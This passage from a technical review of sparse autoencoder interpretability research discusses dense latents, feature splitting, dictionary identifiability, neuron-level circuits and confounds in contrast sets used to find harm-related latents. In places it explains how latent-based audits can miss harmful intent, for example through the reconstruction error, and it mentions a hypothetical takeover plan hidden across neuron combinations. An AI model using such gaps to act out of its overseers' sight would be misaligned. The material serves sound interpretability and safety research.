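Here e_i is the encoder pattern of latent i, d_i is its decoder direction, and sim is cosine similarity. In practice, the score approaches 1 only when both the encoder patterns and the decoder directions are nearly opposite. Most dense latents scored above 0.9, especially those active on more than 30% of tokens.

The position latents respond to more than punctuation. Adding extra line breaks to a text did not affect the paragraph latents, which suggests they follow the real paragraph structure.

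Context-binding latents are the most likely to mislead someone searching for harm-related latents. Sun and colleagues had a language model explain one of them several times, each time using five examples from a single text. One explanation was about violence, death and other negative events. Others were about childhood trauma, totalitarian ideologies and the band Greta Van Fleet. When the examples came from different texts, the explanations were vague, such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts". A researcher whose examples all came from one violent story could easily label this latent "violence".

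Steering suggests that the model uses these directions to keep track of the current topic. For the 11 most successful pairs, a judge model compared steered continuations with passages that had activated each latent. It rated 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the passages came from the same text as the prompt, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. Sun and colleagues could not rule out that the latents have a constant but very abstract meaning.

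Nullspace latents affect the model's confidence. The model rescales the residual stream vector to a standard length before the output layer turns it into a score for each possible next token. Suppose the part of the vector that the output layer uses has length 3, and the part it ignores has length 4 and is at right angles to the first. The whole vector then has length 5, so rescaling it to length 1 leaves the useful part with length 0.6, rather than the 1 it would have without the ignored part. Suppose also that there are only two candidate tokens, and their scores would differ by 5 without the ignored part. With it, they would differ by 3, and the probability of the leading token would fall from 99.3% to 95.3%.

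Sun and colleagues found evidence of this mechanism when they removed the direction of one such pair of latents. The model became more confident, but the effect was much smaller when they held the rescaling factor fixed. Other nullspace latents had a negligible effect on confidence, and their role is unclear.

The common types of dense latent vary by layer. Meaningful-word latents and latents for position in a sentence or paragraph are most common in early layers. Context-binding latents appear mostly in the middle layers, and alphabet latents are dense only in the final layer. In that layer, nullspace latents make up 40% of the dense latents and alphabet latents make up 20%, or 21 latents, which implies about 100 dense latents out of 16,384. The proportion of dense latents is stable through the middle of the model and rises in the last two layers. Across the model, the six types account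 for less than half of all dense latents. Some of the rest may be noisy mixtures of sparse features.

Sun and colleagues also ran a control for the retraining experiment, in which they removed the dense latents' subspace before training new SAEs. They trained another SAE after removing the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents, and it still learned far more dense latents than the SAE trained without the dense subspace. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. This rules out the possibility that removing any subspace of that size would have the same effect. But a signal can be present in the residual stream without the model using it. The steering and confidence experiments are better evidence that the model uses the signal, but they cover only some of the types of dense latents.

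Dense latents are a nuisance in a search for harm partly because they are active so often. If a latent is active on a random 10% of tokens, there is a 99.5% chance that it will be active somewhere in a 50-token prompt. Learning that it was active on a harmful prompt therefore says almost nothing. (Classifiers that use latents to detect harm have to deal with the same problem.)

Comparing average activations can also be misleading. If the harmful prompts in a contrast set are longer than the harmless ones, position latents will help separate them. Alphabet latents could be even more misleading. In a chat model, a latent that promotes tokens starting with "I" would probably be active just before "I can't help with that", so it would rank highly in a comparison of refused and answered requests. Ablating it might even change the reply, although it represents nothing about harm.

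### Counting concepts and surface rules

Browsing a dictionary doesn't show how common each kind of latent is, because people tend to remember the interesting ones. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) took random samples of 1,000 latents from several dictionaries and counted how many represented concepts. Each dictionary had 65,536 latents and came from the same layer of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open model.

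For each latent, a judge model read ten strongly activating passages from different documents, without knowing which type of dictionary the latent came from. It then assigned one of these levels:

- **Level 0:** no reusable rule covers at least six of the passages.
- **Level 1:** a single rule about surface form explains at least eight.
- **Level 2:** a coherent semantic or functional concept is the best explanation for at least six.

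A latent counted as high-level if it reached level 2 and no surface rule alone explained its activations. Surface rules included exact words, fixed phrases, named entities, standard boilerplate, punctuation, local grammar and the spelling of programming terms. For example, a latent active on threats in varied wording would pass, but one active on ten passages that all contain "knife" would fail if the word alone explained the pattern.

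In an ordinary dictionary trained on individual tokens, 17.2% of the sampled latents were high-level, compared with 16.8% in a variant that encourages neighbouring tokens to have similar latents. With samples of 1,000, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points, so these shares are practically the same.

The remaining 83% or so includes latents for which the judge found no rule, as well as those that follow surface rules. The definition is also strict. Named entities count as surface rules, so the latents for Rwanda and the Golden Gate Bridge might fail, even though they respond to more than a name. The judge also had no activation values, which may have made it harder to recognise a latent that responds to one word in a long passage.

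Wang and colleagues got a much higher share of high-level latents by training on longer stretches of text. Their Mean-Chunk dictionary learns to reconstruct the average of the residual stream over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens, and 34.8% of its sampled latents were high-level. Their Joint-Chunk dictionary also learns to predict the average of a neighbouring chunk. In three versions that weighted this prediction task differently, the share ranged from 29.5% to 34.4%. Averaging over chunks therefore seems enough to explain the improvement.

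The squared-error loss helps explain why averaging would matter. If a 128-token chunk has a topic present on every token and an equally strong word feature present on just one, a latent for the topic in a token-level dictionary can reduce the total squared error 128 times as much as a latent for the word. Averaging the chunk keeps the topic at full strength but reduces the word feature to 1/128 of its original strength, so the topic's advantage in squared error becomes 16,384 to 1. Surface details that recur throughout a chunk, such as a format or phrase, survive averaging. Averaging could also hide something a safety researcher wants to find, such as one dangerous instruction in a long, harmless document.

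A high-level latent can still be a nuisance. Latents for cooking, medical advice or sports reporting would all count as high-level. The census separates concepts from surface cues, but it does not identify which concepts matter for safety.

Aswal and Hudelot (2025) sorted latents for safety purposes in *LLMSymGuard*. They trained an SAE with 8,192 latents on the output of the first attention layer of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, using 1,500 harmful prompts. They treated latents with a mean activation of 0.005 or less as dead and discarded them, which left 473. They called a latent "junk" if it was active mainly on punctuation, common function words or boilerplate, and "rich" if it was active on meaningful words related to the subject of the prompt.

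For each latent, Aswal and Hudelot measured how varied its top 100 tokens were, how long the tokens were on average, and how many were common function words. The latents formed two clusters, which broadly matched the labels GPT-4.1 assigned from the same tokens. GPT-4.1 labelled 339 latents as junk and 134 as rich. One junk latent was active on the word "here" in "Okay, here is a hypothetical scenario", an opening that Aswal and Hudelot had added to every prompt. One rich latent was active on words related to crime, law enforcement and evading the police.

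Twenty-eight percent of the remaining latents were rich, but the training data contained no harmless prompts, so the procedure does not distinguish a latent for harmful requests from one for crime as a subject. Every rich latent was also strongly active across several categories of harm. Aswal and Hudelot take this as a sign of polysemanticity, but a latent for the police could be relevant to many crimes and still have a single meaning.

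The cutoff for dead latents could also remove important ones. A latent with a value of 5 on one token in 10,000 has a mean activation of 0.0005, a tenth of the cutoff. An auditor may most want to keep rare but strong latents like this.

### Readable latents in random models

A readable latent might reflect something the model has learned or only the model's input text. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on models that had learned nothing.

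They used Pythia, a family of open research models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. In others, they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, and randomised everything else. They also used the models' weights from before training. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for a token every time it appeared, so "knife" had a different vector each time.

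They then had a language model explain 100 latents from each SAE and use the explanations to judge whether marked tokens in a passage activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction measures were also often similar. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one.

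The control's latents went through the same test and scored near chance. This makes it unlikely that the test format alone revealed the answers, as Chen suspected it could in the Neuronpedia tests. The overlap therefore probably means that SAEs find readable latents in random models.

In the random models, one latent was active on "trainers", whether the word meant shoes or people who train others. Another was active on "Christian", both in "Hans Christian Anderson" and in "Christian leaders". Similarly, a random model could have a latent for "bomb", and an explanation such as "references to explosives" might score well even though the model would lack any concept of a bomb and could not refuse to explain how to build one.

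SAEs can probably find features in random networks partly because text is already sparse, since any given word is absent from most positions. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z lists the few features present and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but keeps the same few features, so an SAE might still recover them. Real transformers also contain nonlinear steps, so this is only part of the explanation. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make their inputs sparser, but they leave open which effect matters more.

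One measure did separate the trained models from the random ones. For each latent, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of its activation across different tokens:

H = −Σ p_t log p_t

Here p_t is the share of the latent's total activation in its top examples that falls on token t. A latent that is active only on "knife" has an entropy of 0, and one whose activation is spread evenly over "stabbed", "shot", "punched" and "strangled" has an entropy of 2 bits. In trained models, average entropy rose from layer to layer, while in random models it stayed lower and did not rise in the same way. The control had high entropy throughout because its latents had no consistent pattern. Only the trained models had latents whose activation was spread over many tokens and whose explanations were still accurate.

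A safety-relevant latent should usually have this combination, but a latent for a list of weapon names would also have it, so the combination doesn't prove that a latent is abstract. Low entropy doesn't prove that a latent is superficial either, since the latent could respond to one word in only one of its meanings.

Heap and colleagues acknowledge two earlier comparisons that favoured trained models. Bricken and colleagues found that explanation scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer models, and Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that their own small models also showed a gap, but that it narrowed in larger models. They also argue that chess is a poor guide to language, because a useful chess concept need not be rare in the way most words are. They object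 to using the average scores as evidence, but do not claim that SAEs fail to find what trained models have learned.

Some latents in Claude are hard to explain by properties of the text alone. Templeton and colleagues found one that was active on the function name "bar" when the code defined "bar" as addition, but not when it defined it as multiplication. The latent was also active when "bar" only called another function that did the adding. When they activated it on code that involved no addition, the model responded as if it had been asked to add.

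## Whether dictionary features are the model's own units

SAEs find readable latents even in models with random weights, so a readable latent may not be a unit the model uses. Comparing dictionaries gives better evidence. If a dictionary reveals the model's own units, retraining it from a different random start should give the same latents, and a larger dictionary should keep the latents of a smaller one. Together, the latents should account for nearly all of the activation. Dictionaries fall short on all three tests to some degree. Researchers disagree about whether better dictionaries will fix this or whether the model's neurons are the right units after all.

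Whether dictionary features are the model's own units affects how to treat nuisance features. Suppose a latent is active on both threats and recipes. The mixture could be noise or a side effect of dictionary training. It could also mean that the model itself groups the two, perhaps because both use imperatives.

### Agreement between training runs

An SAE starts from random weights determined by a number called the seed. To compare two runs with different seeds, researchers pair each latent in one dictionary with at most one latent in the other, then count the pairs that point in similar directions. A common cut-off is a cosine similarity of 0.7, or an angle of about 46°. A similarity of 0.7 is far above what chance would produce, since two random directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

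The evidence from such comparisons is mixed. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Song and colleagues that TopK dictionaries were fairly stable by this measure, and a report from the same year by Paulo and Belrose that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. Paulo and Belrose also found that two SAEs with the same dictionary can produce very different activations for the same text.

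A small example shows how the same dictionary can give two readings. Suppose the space has two dimensions, the dictionary has four latents, and a TopK rule allows two of them to be active:

- d_knife = (1, 0)
- d_instructions = (0, 1)
- d_recipe = (0.6, 0.8)
- d_threat = (0.8, 0.6)

Suppose a text has the activation (1.4, 1.4). One encoder could give "knife" and "instructions" a value of 1.4 each, and another could give "recipe" and "threat" a value of 1 each. Both reconstruct the activation exactly with two latents, so neither the reconstruction error nor the number of active latents is a reason to prefer one. But an auditor would see an active "threat" feature only with the second encoder.

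Nelson and colleagues prove more generally that, for some dictionaries, every continuous encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the data equally well but activates different latents on some of it. They therefore call an SAE identifiable only if independent training runs on unlimited data would give nearly the same directions and activations, apart from the order and sign of the latents.

To rule out rival readings, the dictionary has to keep different combinations of latents apart. The standard condition, known as the restricted isometry property, is

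(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

Here z is a list of latent values, only a few of them nonzero, the columns of D are the latents' directions, and δ is a small number. The example violates this condition because subtracting the second reading from the first gives (1.4, 1.4, −1, −1), which has a squared length of 5.92 but reconstructs to (0, 0).

Nobody can check every combination of latents in a large dictionary, so Nelson and colleagues check only combinations that arise from pairs of activation patterns in real data. They prove that if the condition holds for these, and each concept occurs alongside a sufficiently varied set of other concepts, the activations are nearly identifiable. Among other changes to the standard TopK SAE, they let latents take negative values, so that a single latent can replace a pair of opposite latents like those Sun and colleagues found among dense latents.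 Both versions of the new SAE had lower reconstruction error and were more stable than the standard one.

Stability across seeds is a minimum requirement, because if two runs disagree, at least one of them has missed the model's units. But two runs can also make the same mistake. Absorption lowers the loss whatever the seed, so retraining may well produce the same "deception" latent with the same gaps.

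### Whether larger dictionaries keep earlier latents

A larger dictionary sometimes has several narrow latents where a smaller one has a single broad latent. Researchers call this feature splitting. In one of Templeton and colleagues' smaller dictionaries, a single latent represented San Francisco. In their largest, separate latents for Alcatraz, the Presidio and other places in the city lay close to the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. If every increase in size split latents further, there would be no particular reason to treat any one dictionary's latents as the model's own units.

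Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that splitting is a passing stage. They start from the assumption that every activation is exactly

f(x) = A z(x)

where the columns of A are the directions of "atomic" features, and z(x) gives their strengths, at most K of which are above zero. They also assume that A meets the lower half of the condition above. If the features occur in enough different combinations, no other exact dictionary can have the same size and the same K, or a lower K. A smaller exact dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many features at once.

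A real SAE is much smaller than A and reconstructs the data only approximately. Peng and colleagues nonetheless prove a "recovery principle", which says that such a dictionary still finds the most common atoms. Let p_i be the probability that atom i is present, and let T(m) be the sum of these probabilities for all atoms rarer than the m most common. A dictionary of size m recovers atom i if

p_i ≥ C · T(m)

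for some constant C. The proof requires a suitable number of active latents, and no two atoms may always occur together. (A separate theorem covers features that are special cases of others.)

The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, and even with C as low as 1, the theorem covers only about √m atoms. That is 64 atoms for a dictionary of 4,096 latents and 362 for one of 131,072. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share of the atoms in simulations.

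They tested the theory on Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 latents, and the main training dataset held 90 million texts.

| Prediction | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Many latents in a small dictionary have a match in every larger one | Compare 4,096 latents with each of five larger dictionaries | 72.6% of directions persisted for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron |
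| Dictionaries trained on different data share latents | Compare dictionaries of 16,384 latents from five collections of text | 26% to 59% of directions matched |
| Large enough dictionaries recover both general features and their special cases | Look for latents that match known prefixes, places and species | Average recovery at every level was best at 65,536 or 131,072 latents |

To test the second prediction, they ran the same comparison with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. At most 15% of those directions matched, and the median was 1%. So similarity between the collections of text doesn't fully explain the agreement between the SAEs.

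The first result is also evidence about seed dependence. Dictionaries of different sizes can't start from the same weights, so the latents that persisted did so despite different starts. They tended to be the more common ones, as the theory predicts. This is less helpful for safety work, because a latent for the nerve agent in the earlier example would be among the rare ones, which the recovery principle doesn't guarantee a dictionary will recover. In the second result, between 41% and 74% of latents had no match in a dictionary trained on other text, so much of a dictionary may still depend on the choice of training data.

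The third prediction is the most surprising because it implies that general latents lost to splitting should return. Peng and colleagues explain this with "molecules", learned directions that combine several atoms. Suppose threats come in two kinds, violence and blackmail. A dictionary with room for one latent would learn a direction that is mostly "threat" and is active on both kinds. With room for two, it would learn "threat plus violence" and "threat plus blackmail", so no latent would be active on all threats. With room for three, it could learn "threat", "violence" and "blackmail" separately.

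Words that start with "a" followed this pattern in the Gemini dictionaries. The figures below show the share of words with each prefix on which the best latent for "a" was active:

| Latents in the dictionary | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the 2,048-latent dictionary, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" covered most of the missing words, and each of their directions included part of the direction for "a".

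The general latent may have come back because more latents were allowed to be active, rather than because the dictionary was larger. Peng and colleagues allowed 32 active latents per text in their four smallest dictionaries and 128 in their two largest, which also had the best average recovery. When they allowed 128 in the smaller dictionaries too, the dip for "a" disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents. This fits the higher absorption that Chanin and colleagues found at low L0. An auditor who can't find a general latent for deception should therefore try a dictionary with a higher L0, since a wider one with the same L0 may only split the concept further.

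Molecules could also explain why some latents are active on odd mixtures of topics. One latent in the dictionary of 4,096 was active on the word "transform", the Transformers films, electrical transformers and rotations in geometry. The largest dictionary had separate latents for these. But Peng and colleagues treated the latents of the largest dictionary as stand-ins for atoms, so this shows only that a larger dictionary separates what a smaller one combines, not that it has reached the model's own units.

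Dictionaries for the two models also agreed less than different dictionaries for the same model. With a cut-off of 0.7 for the correlation between activations, about 11,000 of the 131,072 latents (about 8%) had a match in the other model. With a cut-off of 0.5, about 21% had a match.

An embedding model doesn't write replies, so it can't refuse requests. Peng and colleagues call a test on residual streams a natural next step. Until someone runs that test, their results are good evidence that SAEs can find stable common features, but only indirect evidence about the latents that safety researchers study in chat models.

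### Activation that no dictionary explains

The latents of a trained dictionary never account for all of the activation, although the atomic theory assumes that features do. The remainder is the error vector, e = x − x̂, where x is the activation and x̂ is the dictionary's reconstruction of it. In Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries, the error could account for up to 35% of the variance. Because variance measures squared length, the error's typical length could be as much as 59% (the square root of 0.35) of the activation's typical distance from its average. Chris Olah of Anthropic, quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, has said that much of the neural network universe may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

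An auditor who reads only the active latents misses any information in the reconstruction error. If that information concerns a user's intent, the model could act on it while every latent for harm stays at zero. Researchers who trace circuits through latents sometimes include the error as a separate component, which keeps their account of the model's behaviour accurate but adds a part that nobody can interpret.

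If the atomic theory is right, some of the error should come from atoms too rare to have a latent, and larger dictionaries should reduce it. Other structure may not suit a dictionary. Nelson and colleagues describe an SAE as approximating curved surfaces with flat patches. If a model represents the days of the year along a curve, a dictionary might divide it into a dozen latents or a hundred, and the boundaries between them might play no role in the model's computation. Peng and colleagues reply that correlated atoms can produce such curves, and they found small sets of latents that reproduced the curved arrangement of dates and colours. This makes curves compatible with the atomic theory, but it doesn't show that the atoms are more basic than the curves.

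### Circuits made of neurons

Neurons avoid several of these problems. They are part of the model, so they don't depend on the random seed used to train a second network, and together they leave no reconstruction error. Researchers gave up on them because so many seemed polysemantic. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons between neurons and SAEs were made at the wrong place in the model.

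Each layer of a transformer contains an MLP block, which computes a value for each neuron, multiplies these values by a matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. Earlier studies used the result of that multiplication as their "neuron" baseline, but Arora and colleagues used the neuron values themselves. The model applies a nonlinear function to each neuron value separately, which gives individual neurons a special role that the coordinates of the block's output lack.

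They tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The model reads an unfinished sentence such as "The secretaries near the cars", and the measure is how much it prefers "have" to "has". Arora and colleagues estimated each neuron's influence on this preference, kept the most influential ones and set the rest to their average values. They scored each circuit for faithfulness:

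faithfulness = (preference with only the circuit − preference with nothing) / (preference with the full model − preference with nothing)

"With nothing" means that every neuron is held at its average value. If the preference is 4 in the full model, 0 with nothing and 3.8 with the circuit, faithfulness is 0.95. The reverse test holds the circuit's neurons at their averages, which should make the preference disappear.

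Circuits of neuron values were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, though still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap by replacing the usual attribution method, integrated gradients, with RelP, which simplifies the model's nonlinear steps when it traces influence backwards. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect scores on both tests. The team also examined questions that require the model to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small groups of neurons represented intermediate steps such as the state, and steering those neurons changed the answer.

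A small circuit doesn't imply that its neurons have clear meanings. Two hundred neurons could control agreement while each also responds to several unrelated things in other sentences. Agreement is also the kind of general machinery that counts as a nuisance in a search for harm. What the experiment does undermine is the claim that researchers need a dictionary to get a small circuit. (Neurons can also serve as inputs to harm classifiers.)

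### The claim that most neurons have one main job

Nick Cammarata goes much further in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the original evidence for superposition was misread. He had helped propose superposition as the explanation for polysemantic neurons, and he started the OpenAI project that used GPT-4 to explain GPT-2's neurons. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company with a commercial interest in the question.

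From a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main function and another 7% have two related ones. He doesn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. In many current models, a neuron's value can be positive or negative, and a pole is evidently one of these two sides. *Neuron Persona Library*, an online collection, also treats the two sides separately. It records a model's answers to "Who are you?" with each of the model's 442,368 neurons pushed up and, separately, down. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, the speaker is identified as someone or something other than an AI.

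Counting poles gives a higher figure than counting neurons would. If a neuron's two poles were independent, a 90% rate for poles would mean 81% of neurons had one main job at each pole, and those two jobs could still be unrelated.

The estimate also depends on the cut-off for counting an activation. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. Suppose it reaches 10 on the Titanic, 4 on other voyages and 2 on steam engines. With a cut-off at half the maximum, only the Titanic counts, but at a tenth of the maximum all three related subjects do. Cammarata writes that the estimate also varies with depth in the network and with what counts as "one thing". Looking only at strong activations in small samples, he estimates that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, but he warns against treating any single score as precise.

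He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron first learns one pattern during training and then extends to related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined two unrelated things.

Cammarata's best-known example comes from InceptionV1, an image model with a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers long cited it as proof that networks combine unrelated concepts. Cammarata thinks it detects a V shape. Several predictions about other images based on this explanation hold. The neuron responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, and to pool tables but not snail shells, according to Hindustan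 Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. A plain V with no animal or vehicle around it would be a harder test, because it would show how much of the response comes from the shape alone.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural features but the same size and data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in the new version. He repeated this with models across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller models had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for each kind. If the models had used superposition, the smaller ones should have combined cars with unrelated things instead.

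Better tools and looser criteria explain part of the rise in the share of language model neurons that researchers can interpret. In 2023, Cammarata's team at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times reports that he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of the neurons in a new random sample of 500. The model is the same, so all of that change comes from the tools and the definition of success. The newsletter thezvi likewise points out that the figures in the rise from 1.7% to 90% are not directly comparable.

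Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He objects that the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The objection is reasonable because almost any two things share some property. Knives and syringes are both sharp, and threats and recipes both contain imperatives. A rater who can choose any level of abstraction will therefore judge few features to be arbitrary mixtures. Raters could reduce this problem by writing down each description first and then testing it on new examples, including near misses.

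Nanda also worries that explaining individual neurons can't guarantee a complete understanding of the model. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. The same worry applies to SAE latents, since someone could label each one correctly and still not know what they do in combination.

Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. In the new version, Cammarata says that the InceptionV1 neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. Cammarata thus concedes that the older description was accurate but incomplete, and the remaining dispute is whether the grouping was arbitrary. The essay has not been peer reviewed, and the technical paper meant to support its language-model figures had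 not been published when the essay appeared. Others can check some of the claims, since Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream* (2026), announced the release of 8.6 million neurons from nine models in November.

Even if the 90% estimate is correct, it wouldn't settle whether superposition exists. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity. Suppose a model with two neurons represents "knife" as (1, 1) and "threat" as (1, −1). The first neuron is polysemantic because it responds to both, but there is no superposition because the two directions are at right angles and don't interfere.

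The reverse is possible too. Every neuron in an MLP could have one clear function, but because an MLP usually has several times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, the directions they write to the stream could not all be at right angles. Most of the dictionaries discussed so far describe the residual stream. Neurons with clear functions would give researchers an alternative to those dictionaries, but would not show that the stream itself is easy to interpret.

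### How to interpret an odd mixture

These views lead to different treatments of the latent or neuron that is active on both threats and recipes:

| View | What the mixture is | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Interference between overlapping features, so the weaker response is noise | Check whether the weaker response has any consistent effect on the output |
| Atomic features | A molecule, produced by a dictionary with too little room | Train a larger dictionary with a higher L0 and see whether the parts separate |
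| Recursive generalization | One concept and its offshoots | Look for what the examples share, then test that description on new text |

The same examples can fit more than one row. Peng and colleagues consider the "transform" latent a molecule of several atoms. A reader persuaded by Cammarata might say it has one job, detecting a word and its offshoots. The latent splits in a larger dictionary, but this doesn't show which reading is right, because Cammarata also expects broad units to split when there is more room. Testing whether later layers use the parts differently would be more informative. If the parts for films and electrical equipment have the same effect on what the model does next, the split exists only in the dictionary.

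A search for harmful content needs caution on any of these views. Discarding the weaker half of a mixture as noise could remove a related part that explains why the model reacts to certain words. Retraining the dictionary may separate the parts, but it can also introduce new absorption if L0 stays low. Researchers who look for a shared concept may instead mistake a surface cue for a deeper one because its description is persuasive.

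A unit with a single clear function can still be a nuisance. thezvi quotes a passage in which Cammarata describes a neuron that was mostly active on "pr", but also on URLs in Base64, an encoding that turns data into apparently random letters and digits. When he decoded the URLs, he found words containing "pr". The neuron does have a single function, as Cammarata says, which is to detect those two letters. Someone searching for malware might have labelled it "obfuscated code", since attackers often use Base64 to hide commands.

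## Choosing safety features by comparing harmful and harmless text

A dictionary has too many latents to read one by one, so researchers most often shorten the list by comparing two groups of text. They collect a contrast set, such as harmful and harmless requests, and run the model on all of it. They then score each latent by how differently it responds to the two groups and keep the few with the highest scores. This saves work because nobody has to explain the latents that score low. But any difference between the groups can raise a score, including differences in wording that have nothing to do with harm.

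### How to score a latent

The researcher first has to turn a latent's values on each prompt into a single number. Max pooling takes the highest value in the prompt, and mean pooling takes the average. If a latent reaches 5 on the word "sarin" and is inactive on the other 49 tokens of a prompt, max pooling gives 5 and mean pooling gives 0.1. The researcher can also take the value at one fixed position. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, used the marker that ends the user's turn, where the model has processed the whole request but has not started its answer.

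Three possible scores are:

- difference in means: m_harmful − m_harmless
- Cohen's d: (m_harmful − m_harmless) / √((v_harmful + v_harmless) / 2)
- ratio of firing rates: r_harmful / r_harmless

Here m is the mean of the latent's pooled values in a group, v is their variance, and r is the share of prompts on which the latent is active.

The difference in means favours latents with large values. Cohen's d corrects for this by dividing the difference by the typical spread, so doubling all of a latent's values leaves d unchanged. The ratio ignores activation strength and favours rare latents. Suppose a latent reaches 5 on one of 100 harmful prompts and is inactive on 100 harmless ones. Its difference in means is 0.05 and its d is 0.14, but its ratio is infinite. The latent could represent a nerve agent, or it could have fired once by accident. A ratio is therefore hard to use without a minimum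 firing rate or a constant in the denominator.

Pooling can itself create differences between harmful and harmless prompts. Suppose a latent is active at strength 1 on a random 1% of tokens. With max pooling, it is active on 18% of 20-token prompts and 63% of 100-token prompts. If the harmful prompts were 100 tokens long and the harmless ones 20, this latent would get a d of about 1.0 without representing anything. Mean pooling avoids that problem, but it dilutes the effect of a single informative word in a long prompt.

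### An invented example of a confound

Suppose a contrast set has 100 harmful prompts (80 commands and 20 questions) and 100 harmless prompts (20 commands and 80 questions). One latent has the value 1 on every command and 0 on every question. Another latent responds to harm and has the value 1 on 60 harmful prompts and 5 harmless ones.

The command latent's means are 0.8 and 0.2. A value that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.16 in both groups, so its d is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The harm latent's variances are 0.24 and 0.0475, so its d is 0.55/0.38, or about 1.45.

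| | Command latent | Harm latent |
|---|---|---|
| Active on harmful prompts | 80% | 60% |
| Active on harmless prompts | 20% | 5% |
| Difference in means | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| Cohen's d | 1.5 | 1.45 |
| Ratio of firing rates | 4 | 12 |
| Cohen's d if commands are equally common in both groups | 0 | 1.45 |

The nuisance latent ranks first on two of the three scores. The harm latent ranks first on the ratio, but a search that keeps dozens of latents would probably keep the command latent too.

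Balancing the prompts solves the problem. If commands were equally common in both groups, the command latent's d would fall to 0. The harm latent's d would not change, provided that it detects harm equally well in commands and questions. The researcher could balance this set by keeping 20 commands and 20 questions from each group, discarding 60% of the data. Alternatively, the researcher could keep all the data by comparing commands only with commands and questions only with questions. Either way, the researcher must first recognize that commands could be a confound.

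Real contrast sets often have such imbalances because the two groups come from different collections. Habibi and colleagues compared 5,500 harmful prompts, mostly from safety benchmarks, with 5,500 harmless ones, partly from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Their dictionary had 12,288 latents and came from layer 10 of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model. They kept the 75 latents whose mean activation differed by more than 0.1 between the two groups. Of these, 25 were more active on harmful prompts and 50 on harmless ones.

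One of the 50 features responds to exercises such as "Generate a sentence using the following words: gargle, atomic, cloud." The 50 examples that activated it most strongly were all harmless. It was probably selected because the harmless collections contain many such exercises, and it has little to do with what makes a request safe.

### Matching the texts

A better contrast set pairs texts that differ only in the property of interest. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite queries to remove one concept and keep everything else as similar as possible. They used 10,000 such pairs about politics, pornography, violence and terror. In one pair, a shooting game in which "terrorist organizations" have taken over a military camp becomes a game about "enemy forces". A latent for commands or video games should respond equally to both versions.

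A latent for the word "terrorist" would still separate the harmful text from its harmless rewrite, because removing a concept usually removes its words. The rewriting can also change more than intended. In one pair, an insult full of swearing becomes "What is the problem with your behavior?", so a latent for informal language could be mistaken for a latent for insults.

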